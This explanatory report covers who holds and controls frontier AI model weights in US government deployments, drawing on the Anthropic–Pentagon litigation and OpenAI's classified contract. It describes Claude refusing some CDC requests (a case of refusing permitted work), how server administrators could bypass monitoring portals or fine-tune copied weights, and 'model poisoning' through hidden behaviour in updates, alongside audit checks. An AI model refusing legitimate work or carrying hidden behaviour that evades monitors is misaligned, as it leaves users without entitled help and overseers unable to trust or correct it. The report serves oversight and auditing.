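# Who holds the weights when governments buy frontier AI models

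## Model weights, their safeguards and what makes a copy ungated

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Governments buy access to these models for office work, intelligence analysis and military planning. The vendor, a cloud company, an intermediary or the agency itself must hold the files that make the model run. Custody is practical control over a copy of those files. A party can have custody without owning the model or paying for it.

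Custody matters because anyone who has the weights and controls suitable computers can use the model. A purchase normally comes with approvals, restrictions and records that keep this use within agreed limits. Some of these safeguards are built into the weights, some run on nearby servers and some exist only in written documents, so a copy running elsewhere may lack most of them.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

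A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a piece of text. In training, the vendor's computers adjust the weights repeatedly, first until the model predicts text well and then until it follows instructions and carries out tasks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with the know-how that goes into building a model. Know-how spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's memories, whereas weights are a discrete digital object that an organisation can gather onto secured servers. Custody of weights is therefore workable, because an auditor can ask where every copy of the files is.

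Inference is the use of a finished model. Serving software loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. It splits the user's request into tokens (short pieces of text), uses the weights to compute which token should come next, adds that token and repeats until the answer is complete. An agent works the same way, except that part of its output is commands for other software to carry out. Inference does not change the weights, so the file contains no trace of what anyone asked. Records of use exist only if the surrounding software writes them.

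Running a model takes the weights, computers with enough memory, and serving software that fits the model's design. Anyone who has all three can run the model without the vendor's permission or a connection to the vendor.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it changes the weights. For example, before releasing the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, the French developer Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the successful attempts. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%, and the share of malicious cybersecurity requests it refused rose from 95% to 97%. Most holders of a copy lack a developer's staff and computing budget, but the permission Mistral's engineers had was simply to write a new version of the weights and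 put it into service.

### Three layers of safeguard

The lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) produced a clear public account of how a vendor protects a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the account as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The account covers training that makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably, software that monitors for harmful activity in real time, and a usage policy that customers accept.

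Trained behaviour is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads Mistral Large 4 also gets its refusals. Mistral measured an average refusal rate of 96.6% on the cybersecurity prompts of three public test sets, which means that about one malicious request in thirty got through. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, refused 51% of the same prompts. Better training cannot fully remove one limitation, which is that the model has only the text in front of it to go on. If a request states that a court has approved a search, the model usually has no way to check. Trained behaviour can also change when the weights do. Mistral's extra training raised the refusal rate by two points, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that another holder's training would also raise it.

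Classifiers and monitors are separate programs that run alongside the model. A classifier scores a request or an answer for signs of misuse and, depending on how the operator has set it up, may block the exchange, alert somebody or only record the score. None of this software is in the weights file, so a copy loaded on another machine runs without it unless someone installs it there. Installed safeguards also differ in whether they can intervene and who reads their output. On Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, a monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything.

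The usage policy is a set of promises. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it "a purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon's use of Claude, one that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. A policy binds only the parties that accept it, so it does not bind a person who obtains a copy of the model without any agreement. A vendor can act on a breach only after learning of it. An any-lawful-use clause overrides the policy by letting the government use the model for every lawful purpose, but does not by itself change the weights or the classifiers.

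| Layer | Where it sits | Who can alter it | When someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | In the weights | Anyone who can fine-tune the copy or swap in another version | It travels with the file |
| Classifiers and monitoring | In separate software around the model | Whoever administers the servers that run it | It stays behind unless someone reinstalls it |
| Usage policy | In a contract | The contracting parties | It still binds those parties, but not a stranger to the contract |

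### What makes a copy ungated

A gate is a required approval, restriction or record on the use of a model, such as a supervisor's sign-off, a classifier that blocks certain requests, or a log that another office reads. An ungated copy is a working copy that someone can use without passing through the gates the parties agreed on. Weights on a disk with no server to run them, or encrypted with a key that someone else holds, are not yet a working copy, though they may be one step away.

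Whether a copy is ungated depends on the person using it as well as on the machine. An analyst may be able to reach a model only through a portal that checks identity and logs every request, while an administrator of the underlying server may be able to send requests straight to the serving software. The copy is then ungated for the administrator but not for the analyst, even though nobody has stolen anything and the files are where the contract requires them to be. A copy that runs without any of the vendor's classifiers is still gated if the parties agreed on the agency's own approvals and logs and nobody can bypass them. Trained refusals do not count as gates because they are part of the model itself, so an ungated copy may well still refuse some requests.

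A group might want an ungated copy because large undertakings otherwise need many people, and each of them can refuse, stall or tell someone. Suppose an office wanted to search ten million private files for critics of a minister. An analyst who reads 200 files a day, 250 days a year, gets through 50,000, so the job would take 200 analysts one year. Any of them could go to an inspector general, a court or a newspaper. If a model does the reading, a handful of people may be enough. Writers on AI-enabled coups build on this point. The group may be a whole government or a faction, meaning a small group inside an agency, vendor or contractor that acts without the organization's authority.

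A gated copy brings back some of the missing witnesses, because somebody has to approve the job or will find ten million files in the log. This safeguard works only if that person is outside the faction and free to object. The danger is also limited because models make mistakes, some acts need a person on the spot or a legally binding signature, and the faction in the example would still have to get hold of the files. An ungated copy removes one obstacle among several, but many legal protections have implicitly relied on that obstacle.

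### The right to use a model and the five custody questions

A licence to use a model and possession of its files can each exist without the other. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million people who used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, in the portal's first five months. They are allowed to send requests to the models there, but that does not give them the weights. A cloud company can have the files on its disks without any right to use them for its own purposes. A vendor may own a model but have no way to reach a copy it has delivered. An agency's right to use a model ends when its contract expires, but files on its servers remain until someone deletes them.

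For this reason a statement such as "the government has a licence" or "the vendor retains ownership" settles very little about custody. Five questions get closer, and they apply to each copy separately, including backups and test copies:

1. Who can read it? To read the weights is to be able to copy them, and every new copy needs its own set of answers.
2. Who can run it? This covers people who send requests through the normal route, people who can go round that route, and people who can start the copy on other computers.
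3. Who can change it? Changes include fine-tuning, swapping in another version, and switching off or loosening the software around the model.
4. Who can stop it? The power to cancel a contract or close user accounts is not the same as the power to shut down a running copy.
5. Who sees its records? It matters just as much whether the people whose actions appear in the records can edit or delete them.

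A useful answer names a role, such as "the cloud company's storage administrators", and gives its source, because a contract term, a company's public statement and a guess based on how such systems usually work deserve different degrees of trust. "The agency" is rarely a useful answer, because a faction is by definition only part of it.

### How much hardware a copy needs

The second question depends partly on who has big enough computers. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains that running a model at a useful speed requires keeping all its weights in accelerator memory. This applies even to designs that use only a small part of the model at a time. Mistral Large 4 uses about 49 billion of its parameters for any one token, but it may use different ones for the next, so all its parameters stay loaded.

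Take a model of one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

NVIDIA gives its H200 accelerator 141 GB of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

One server can therefore load the model, with 128 GB to spare.

The leading vendors do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for Claude or GPT. Mistral Large 4 offers only a rough comparison. According to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters in a 1.06 TB file. The file fits on the H200 server but leaves under 70 GB of working memory for requests in progress, which is tight. The serving guides that Digital Matters compared use two H200 servers for the full-size file, or a single server of the newer B300 accelerators, which has 2.1 TB of memory. The *Kimi K2 Instruct*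 guide from vLLM, an open-source serving project, similarly puts the smallest set-up for long inputs to another trillion-parameter model at 16 accelerators.

Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Engineers can store most weights in about half a byte each, usually with a small loss of quality. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* guide reports a successful test of such a copy of a trillion-parameter model, which needs about 640 GB, on one server of eight H200s. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* guide describes a much more compressed version, at roughly 230 GB, that fits on a high-end desktop computer. By Unsloth's own measure, it keeps 91% of the original's accuracy in choosing the next token.

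Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The compressed version that the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded was 1,561 GB, which is too large for the H200 server but fits on one with eight B300s.

If the leading closed models are anywhere near these sizes, a working copy needs only one or a few servers, which a single office could buy. An inventory that counts data centres, or even racks, is too coarse to reveal it. However, this estimate covers only memory. One server can answer a limited number of requests at a time, so a group that wanted the work of 200 analysts quickly might need many more machines. An auditor can therefore look for unexplained computing capacity, among other things.

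### Impact Levels and classified cloud regions

American defence contracts usually describe the place where a model runs by its Impact Level, the Pentagon's grading of cloud systems by the sensitivity of their data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, defines four levels in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). IL2 is for unclassified information that needs no special control, IL4 for controlled unclassified information, IL5 for controlled information that needs extra protection, and IL6 for classified information up to Secret. The guide doesn't cover missions above Secret, so it has no IL7, but the War Department uses the term. In 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its "IL6 and IL7 network environments", and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*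 explains IL7 as the grade for top secret and other highly sensitive material.

Classified work often runs in classified cloud regions, which are data centres that commercial cloud companies operate for such work, apart from the public internet. At IL6, DISA accepts only department or federal community clouds that stand alone or connect to Secret networks. This separation keeps outsiders away, but it can also prevent the vendor from accessing its own model.

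An Impact Level is evidence of how data is protected, not of whether a classifier runs beside the model or who could copy the weights. DISA's division of security duties is a better guide to who could copy them, because the people who secure a layer of the system usually have privileged access to it. When an agency rents bare computing infrastructure, the cloud company secures the physical servers and storage, and the agency secures the operating systems and applications it installs. When the agency buys a finished application, the cloud company secures everything from the network up to the application. In an on-premises cloud, the agency secures everything, including the hardware. A street address is weak evidence of custody, because DISA defines "on-premises" by control, and part of a commercial building qualifies if department personnel control it directly.

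Access to the weights can also depend on who holds the encryption keys. DISA requires that systems at every level be able to encrypt stored department data with keys that only the agency controls, partly to make access harder for the cloud company's own staff. That rule covers the department's data, but the weights belong to the vendor, so a contract should state whether they get the same protection and who holds the keys. Encrypting stored files also doesn't determine who can access the weights while the model is running.

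Governments mostly obtain frontier models through three custody arrangements. In the first, the model runs in a cloud company's classified region, where the vendor may or may not keep operating its safeguards. In the second, the agency holds the weights on hardware it controls. In the third, users reach the model through an intermediary platform, and the intermediary, a cloud company or the vendor may hold the weights. Deployments can combine these arrangements. DefenseScoop reported that Claude, which ran in classified clouds, reached the Pentagon's classified users through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir.

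## A vendor's model in a classified cloud: Claude Gov

Claude Gov, the national security version of Claude, is the best documented case of a vendor's model in a classified cloud, because Anthropic and the Pentagon litigated over it in two courts in 2026 and had to describe in public filings who could do what to the model. The dispute began when the Pentagon sought a contractual right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label that bars a supplier from defence procurement, and Anthropic sued.

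A trial court in California and an appeals court in Washington therefore had to consider how much control a vendor keeps over a model after delivering it. Neither had to decide who else could copy the model's files. As a result, the evidence covers Anthropic in detail but includes little about anyone further down the supply chain.

### The route to military users

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's only role in a deployment is to provide the model to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it. Once the government has approved the model, military users access it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir. Other contractors build Claude into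 their own products. An analyst may therefore use one company's platform to query a model that runs on another company's servers and that Anthropic trained but can no longer access.

After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude also received authorisation for unclassified work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. An auditor cannot learn from these approvals where Claude Gov's weights are stored or who administers that storage.

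The court's account of deployment refers only to unnamed "third-party cloud providers". The ownership disclosure in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the appeals court, lists Google and Amazon Web Services, which both sell cloud computing, as the only public companies that own 10% or more of Anthropic's stock. If either hosts Claude Gov, the company that stores the files also owns part of the vendor. That is a reason to ask about the host's access, but it is not evidence of misuse.

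### No kill switch after delivery

The Pentagon at first based its case on the fear of remote interference. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, wrote in a four-page memorandum of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Michael was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the same time.

In its brief, Anthropic replied that it has "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model, and that they cannot operate or read any classifier or monitor there. The district court accepted this account in its ruling of 27 August 2026, finding that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see what users ask it. Anthropic cannot read the monitor's risk scores either, so it can rely only on the usage policy,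 which is just a contract.

The court described these facts as undisputed, but much of the technical detail comes from a declaration (a signed statement that a party submits as evidence) by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that it was powerless. Still, the Pentagon runs or supervises the systems in question and had good reason to contradict Ramasamy. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude, but Michael's next declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers told the court that live access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Ramasamy's account is probably true, because the Pentagon was best placed to disprove it and stopped trying.

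The point was somewhat less settled in the appeals court. Michael submitted another declaration there, arguing that Anthropic "can continue to affect the functioning of its models" after delivery, and mentioned Anthropic engineers who hold security clearances. Anthropic answered that those engineers can get access only from the Pentagon and work under its oversight. According to the docket in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's online collection of court cases, the government wrote to the court on 12 May to update statements in its brief and declaration, so anyone relying on the government's version will also need that letter.

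The engineers are therefore an exception. Anthropic employees can get near a deployed copy if the Pentagon lets them in. Their account permissions would determine what they could then do, but Anthropic's brief does not describe those permissions.

All of this applies to Claude Gov in classified systems. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. A civilian agency might have either version, because in August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. A contract that mentions only "Claude" doesn't specify which version it covers.

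Anthropic can also learn about a use of its model by talking to people. A vendor that can't monitor use technically has to ask questions to find out whether a customer is following its usage policy. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software company that supports Pentagon operations, and Michael took it as questioning Claude's use in that operation. The district court could not tell from the government's record whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, about law and morality, or about something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's memorandum nevertheless cited the episode as a sign of hostility, and it became part of the case for excluding Anthropic.

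### How a new version gets approved

Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program. To change the model's behaviour it trains a new model, which completely replaces the old one. Each replacement goes through the same steps:

1. Anthropic trains the new model and provides it to the Pentagon or a main contractor.
2. The cloud companies and the Pentagon carry out security testing and their own evaluations.
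3. The evaluators send the model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines and with human answers.
4. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but neither performs nor supervises the evaluation.
5. The government decides whether to approve the model for operational use.

The steps come from Ramasamy's declaration, and the government relied on the same description when it defended its own testing. They are an effective check on the vendor because Anthropic cannot install a new version unannounced, and if the government rejects a new model, the old one can stay in service. Anthropic's remaining power is to withhold the next version, which could matter a good deal to a customer that wants current capabilities but would not affect the copy already running.

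A deployed model is also static, meaning it does not change or degrade on its own, so Michael's worry about "drift" does not apply. But the finding covers only Anthropic and the model itself. Someone else with enough permissions on the servers might still be able to fine-tune the weights or swap in another file. Neither the court's account of deployment nor Anthropic's brief identifies who has such permissions.

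The government eventually argued that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden harmful behaviour, which its lawyers called "model poisoning". Testing reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because evaluators can try only a small share of the prompts that users might send. The district court did not dismiss the possibility, but observed that many defence technology vendors could try to introduce unwanted functions through an update, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court found no reason to think that Anthropic would do this, and no explanation of why the Pentagon's tests would fail to catch it.

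### Influence before delivery

Anthropic says it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon, but only before operational deployment, through training. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives two examples from Claude models generally. Anthropic has disabled specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains the models to follow a "constitution" of broader principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. For Claude Gov, Anthropic adjusted the training in the customer's favour, so that Claude Gov handles classified material better than the commercial version, which may refuse to work with such material.

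Suppose Anthropic delivers a model in January and learns in June that an agency is using it to sort Americans by their political views. Anthropic cannot switch that copy off or make it stricter. It had to train in any refusals before delivery, without knowing how requests would be worded. A model that can judge a request only by the user's description may do a forbidden job that the user calls foreign intelligence, or refuse a permitted one that looks like domestic surveillance.

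In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The district court saw no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution.

It is unclear whether the same refusals could happen on Claude Gov, because the court's account does not establish whether the model's training or a separate classifier caused them. If it was a classifier, they could not happen on Claude Gov, where the monitor cannot block anything. If it was training, they could, and they would be slower to fix because Anthropic cannot adjust a deployed Claude Gov model. Changing its trained behaviour would normally require a new model and another round of approval.

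The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions. Michael said it had, because its leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Anthropic says it offered contract language giving up any operational veto. Even on Michael's account, the Pentagon would only have been promising to call, and the model would have kept running if nobody did.

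### Two designations under two statutes

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the company received both notices on 4 March 2026. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 legislation about the Pentagon's sensitive technology systems. The second, section 4713 of title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies more widely. Congress required challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases about the same events.

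| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

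The district court read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated and argued about its restrictions publicly, so the court considered it a stubborn negotiator rather than an adversary. The court also found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no advance notice. It ordered the section 3252 designation cancelled but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

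A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a risk in Claude. In summarising that support, the majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model, occasions when those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. The majority wrote that this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Its summary did not mention remote access.

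The judges had hinted at this approach when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

Much of the decision depended on the verb "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. The majority also took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On these definitions, a vendor that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk, whatever its motive.

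Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. Based on the 2018 law's wording and legislative history, she read it as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor counts as a definite manipulator, not merely a risk, as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

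The majority's concern has some basis, because a customer that cannot inspect a model's reasoning cannot be sure in advance when it will refuse, and a refusal during an operation could do harm. But two parts of the evidence are weak when applied to Claude Gov. The CDC refusals, the only ones the district court described, involved the commercial model. And a dispute over the usage policy cannot by itself make a deployed model refuse anything, because the policy is only a contract. At most, the dispute could make the Pentagon wonder what Anthropic had trained into the model or would train into the next one.

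The rulings conflict less on the technical facts than their outcomes suggest. Anthropic can lack any access to a deployed model and still have shaped, months earlier, what that model will refuse. The district court gave most weight to the lack of access, and the D.C. Circuit to Anthropic's earlier influence. The different wording of the statutes explains part of the remaining disagreement, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. The district court found retaliation for speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The courts also disagreed about whether the process was fair. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion.

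Once a model is in a classified cloud, the vendor cannot see the monitoring or enforce the policy, so trained behaviour is the only safeguard it can be sure is still there. The D.C. Circuit majority treated that safeguard as evidence of risk. A vendor that wants to keep a Pentagon contract now has a reason to train fewer restrictions into the model, or at least to agree on them with the customer before delivery.

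The section 4713 designation remains in force. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June and that Anthropic filed a second petition in response. The D.C. Circuit combined the two cases and, in September, rejected both petitions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The full court had not acted by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the September ruling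 is the law that drafters have to work with for now.

### The five custody questions

For a copy of Claude Gov already running in a classified cloud, the answers to the five questions are much firmer for Anthropic than for anyone else. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from how such systems usually work.

| Question | Anthropic | Pentagon, contractors and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Nobody remotely; possibly an engineer whom the Pentagon admits | Probably the storage administrators and whoever holds the encryption keys; no names or roles are public |
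| Who can run it? | Nobody remotely | Users on partner platforms; probably server administrators, who may be able to bypass those platforms |
| Who can change it? | Nobody remotely; Anthropic can offer a new model for approval | The government approves replacements; who could fine-tune or swap the files is unknown |
| Who can stop it? | Nobody | The Pentagon; probably also the cloud company and, for its own users, the platform operator |
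| Who sees its records? | Nobody; Anthropic sees neither prompts nor risk scores | Unknown, as is who could edit or delete them |

A vendor in this position can prevent some kinds of use by training the model to refuse them, as long as the refusals work and survive the customer's testing. It can also decline to supply the next version or refuse to sign a contract. After delivery, it cannot stop a particular job, and it learns how the model is used only if the customer, a partner or a journalist tells it. If a faction inside an agency began to misuse Claude Gov, Anthropic would not see it happen, and the faction would not need anyone at Anthropic to cooperate.

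The monitor's risk scores could supply another witness, but only if somebody outside the agency's chain of command reads them.

The largest unknown is the cloud company's access. Under the Pentagon's division of security duties, that access depends on whether the agency rents bare servers or buys the model as a finished service. Descriptions of Claude Gov as running "in a classified cloud" fit either arrangement, and they also leave unclear who holds the encryption keys for the weights.

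Both the cloud companies and the Pentagon evaluate each new model before approval, so people at both must be able to run it then, whether on a shared installation or separate copies. The public descriptions of the process do not cover what happens to a test copy when the evaluation ends, or to the old model when a new one replaces it. An auditor should ask for a list of every copy, including test copies and retired versions, and the accounts that can read each one.

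## A deployment whose safeguards the vendor still runs: OpenAI's classified agreement

Anthropic cannot read the monitor that runs beside Claude Gov or stop a copy it has delivered. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says the Pentagon agreed to a classified deployment whose safeguards OpenAI keeps running. If so, OpenAI's staff could be the outside witnesses that Claude Gov lacks. Most of the evidence is OpenAI's own account. The main check on that account is a set of contract papers that the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act, the US public records law. The Intercept described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* in September 2026.

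### The published terms

The classified deal extends an older contract. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract-tracking site HigherGov lists it as an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract that is exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. On 27 February 2026, the same week the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI signed an update that covers classified networks.

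The next day OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract is looser than the red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon dropped that requirement, the clause might no longer prohibit anything.

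OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law that this appears to be wrong. The extracts seem to support them. The only cited authority with a date is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, and the sentence that cites it is about testing. Elsewhere the wording is "applicable law", which most naturally means the law in force when somebody uses the model.

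OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), a vendor's rights depend on how the government bought the product, the type of contract and the terms the parties negotiated. A government breach usually doesn't entitle an ordinary federal contractor to terminate. Other transaction agreements may give vendors broader rights, but OpenAI has not published a termination clause or explained whether termination would let it shut down a running copy of its model.

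With contract language this loose, the protection depends mostly on the technical arrangements.

### Four claims and how to check them

OpenAI says the deployment is cloud-only, with no models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). This limits where copies of the weights may be, which helps establish who can read them. But OpenAI does not name the cloud company in its statement, and the "cloud" could be an on-premises one that the Pentagon controls. To confirm the claim, an auditor would need the system design that the contract refers to, an inventory of every copy, a list of the roles that administer the storage, and the identity of whoever holds the encryption keys.

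OpenAI uses the same claim to rule out fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model at the edge. That probably does exclude a model on board a weapon that has lost its connection, but a cloud model could still help choose targets. The Intercept recounts a March report in the Wall Street Journal that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran.

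The second claim is that OpenAI runs the safety stack, its name for the classifiers, monitoring and other safeguards around a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government would let the company build its own stack and, if the model refused a task, would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to Fortune (2026). Control of the stack is relevant to two custody questions: who can change the software around the model, and who sees its records. OpenAI says that running and updating the classifiers will let it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.

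On a classified network, "run" could mean that OpenAI's cleared employees have administrator accounts and read the alerts. It could also mean that OpenAI writes the software and the cloud company or the Pentagon operates it, in which case OpenAI might see no more than Anthropic does. An auditor would therefore ask which accounts can alter or switch off a classifier, what changes have been made, and which positions receive the alerts. The auditor could also have someone send a harmless request that the classifier should flag through every route by which a user or administrator can reach the model, and then check for the alert.

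OpenAI also says it is not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. This concerns who can change the model, but only up to delivery. It does not cover what somebody with the right permissions might do to the weights afterwards. OpenAI's statement doesn't define "guardrails off", and a model could go through safety training and still refuse much less than ChatGPT does. Two checks would help:

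- a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the auditor compares the approved version with the running one, and repeats this from time to time, fine-tuning or a swapped file will show up.
- refusal rates for the commercial and classified versions on the same set of prompts. A fingerprint can only confirm that the file is the approved one, not that the approved one is strict.

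Finally, OpenAI says that cleared engineers will help the government on site, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". These staff could see how the model is used, depending on their roles. Someone who approves sensitive requests beforehand can prevent a use, and someone who reads logs can report it, but someone who advises on model quality may never learn of it. The auditor would need to see each post's account permissions and some record of what its holder has reviewed.

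Secrecy rules may also prevent a researcher who finds a breach from explaining it to a manager who lacks clearance. Unless the contract names a cleared person outside the operating unit who can receive such reports and act on them, the breach may go unaddressed.

### The March amendment

The February terms drew heavy criticism, mostly over surveillance. The original clause protected Americans' "private information", which arguably left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government buys from brokers. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reports that Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had also negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. On 2 March OpenAI published the new language, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The restriction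 also covers commercially acquired data.

When Axios reported the change, the parties had agreed on the wording but had not formally signed it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) repeated this the next day. The contract document that The Intercept later obtained is dated 27 February, so it does not show whether they signed the change.

The word "intentionally" is a weak point. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government usually treats Americans' records in bulk purchases as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to surveil any. The government has also long maintained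 that "surveillance" covers collecting data but not searching data it already has, and searching is what an agency would want a language model to do.

OpenAI also reported the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This is the only part of the amendment that directly concerns who can run the model. The exclusion does not appear in the clauses OpenAI quoted, so outsiders have only OpenAI's report of it. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the Pentagon to run a job for it. An auditor could answer the first question with a list of accounts by agency, but would need a log of who asked for the work, as well as who typed the request, to answer the second.

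### What the released contract papers confirm

The Intercept sued for the records with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the prototype contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed with the Pentagon in 2025, plus later amendments. Only OpenAI's contract reflects a deployment on classified networks.

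That document supports the claim about engineers. In it, OpenAI agrees to embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, to help government employees install and use the system. The clause, as The Intercept reports it, is about support, and the passages The Intercept describes don't mention the cleared safety researchers, who matter more as a check. Embedding could even weaken oversight, since engineers who spend their days helping a unit succeed may come to see its problems as their own. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thought the close collaboration cast some doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use.

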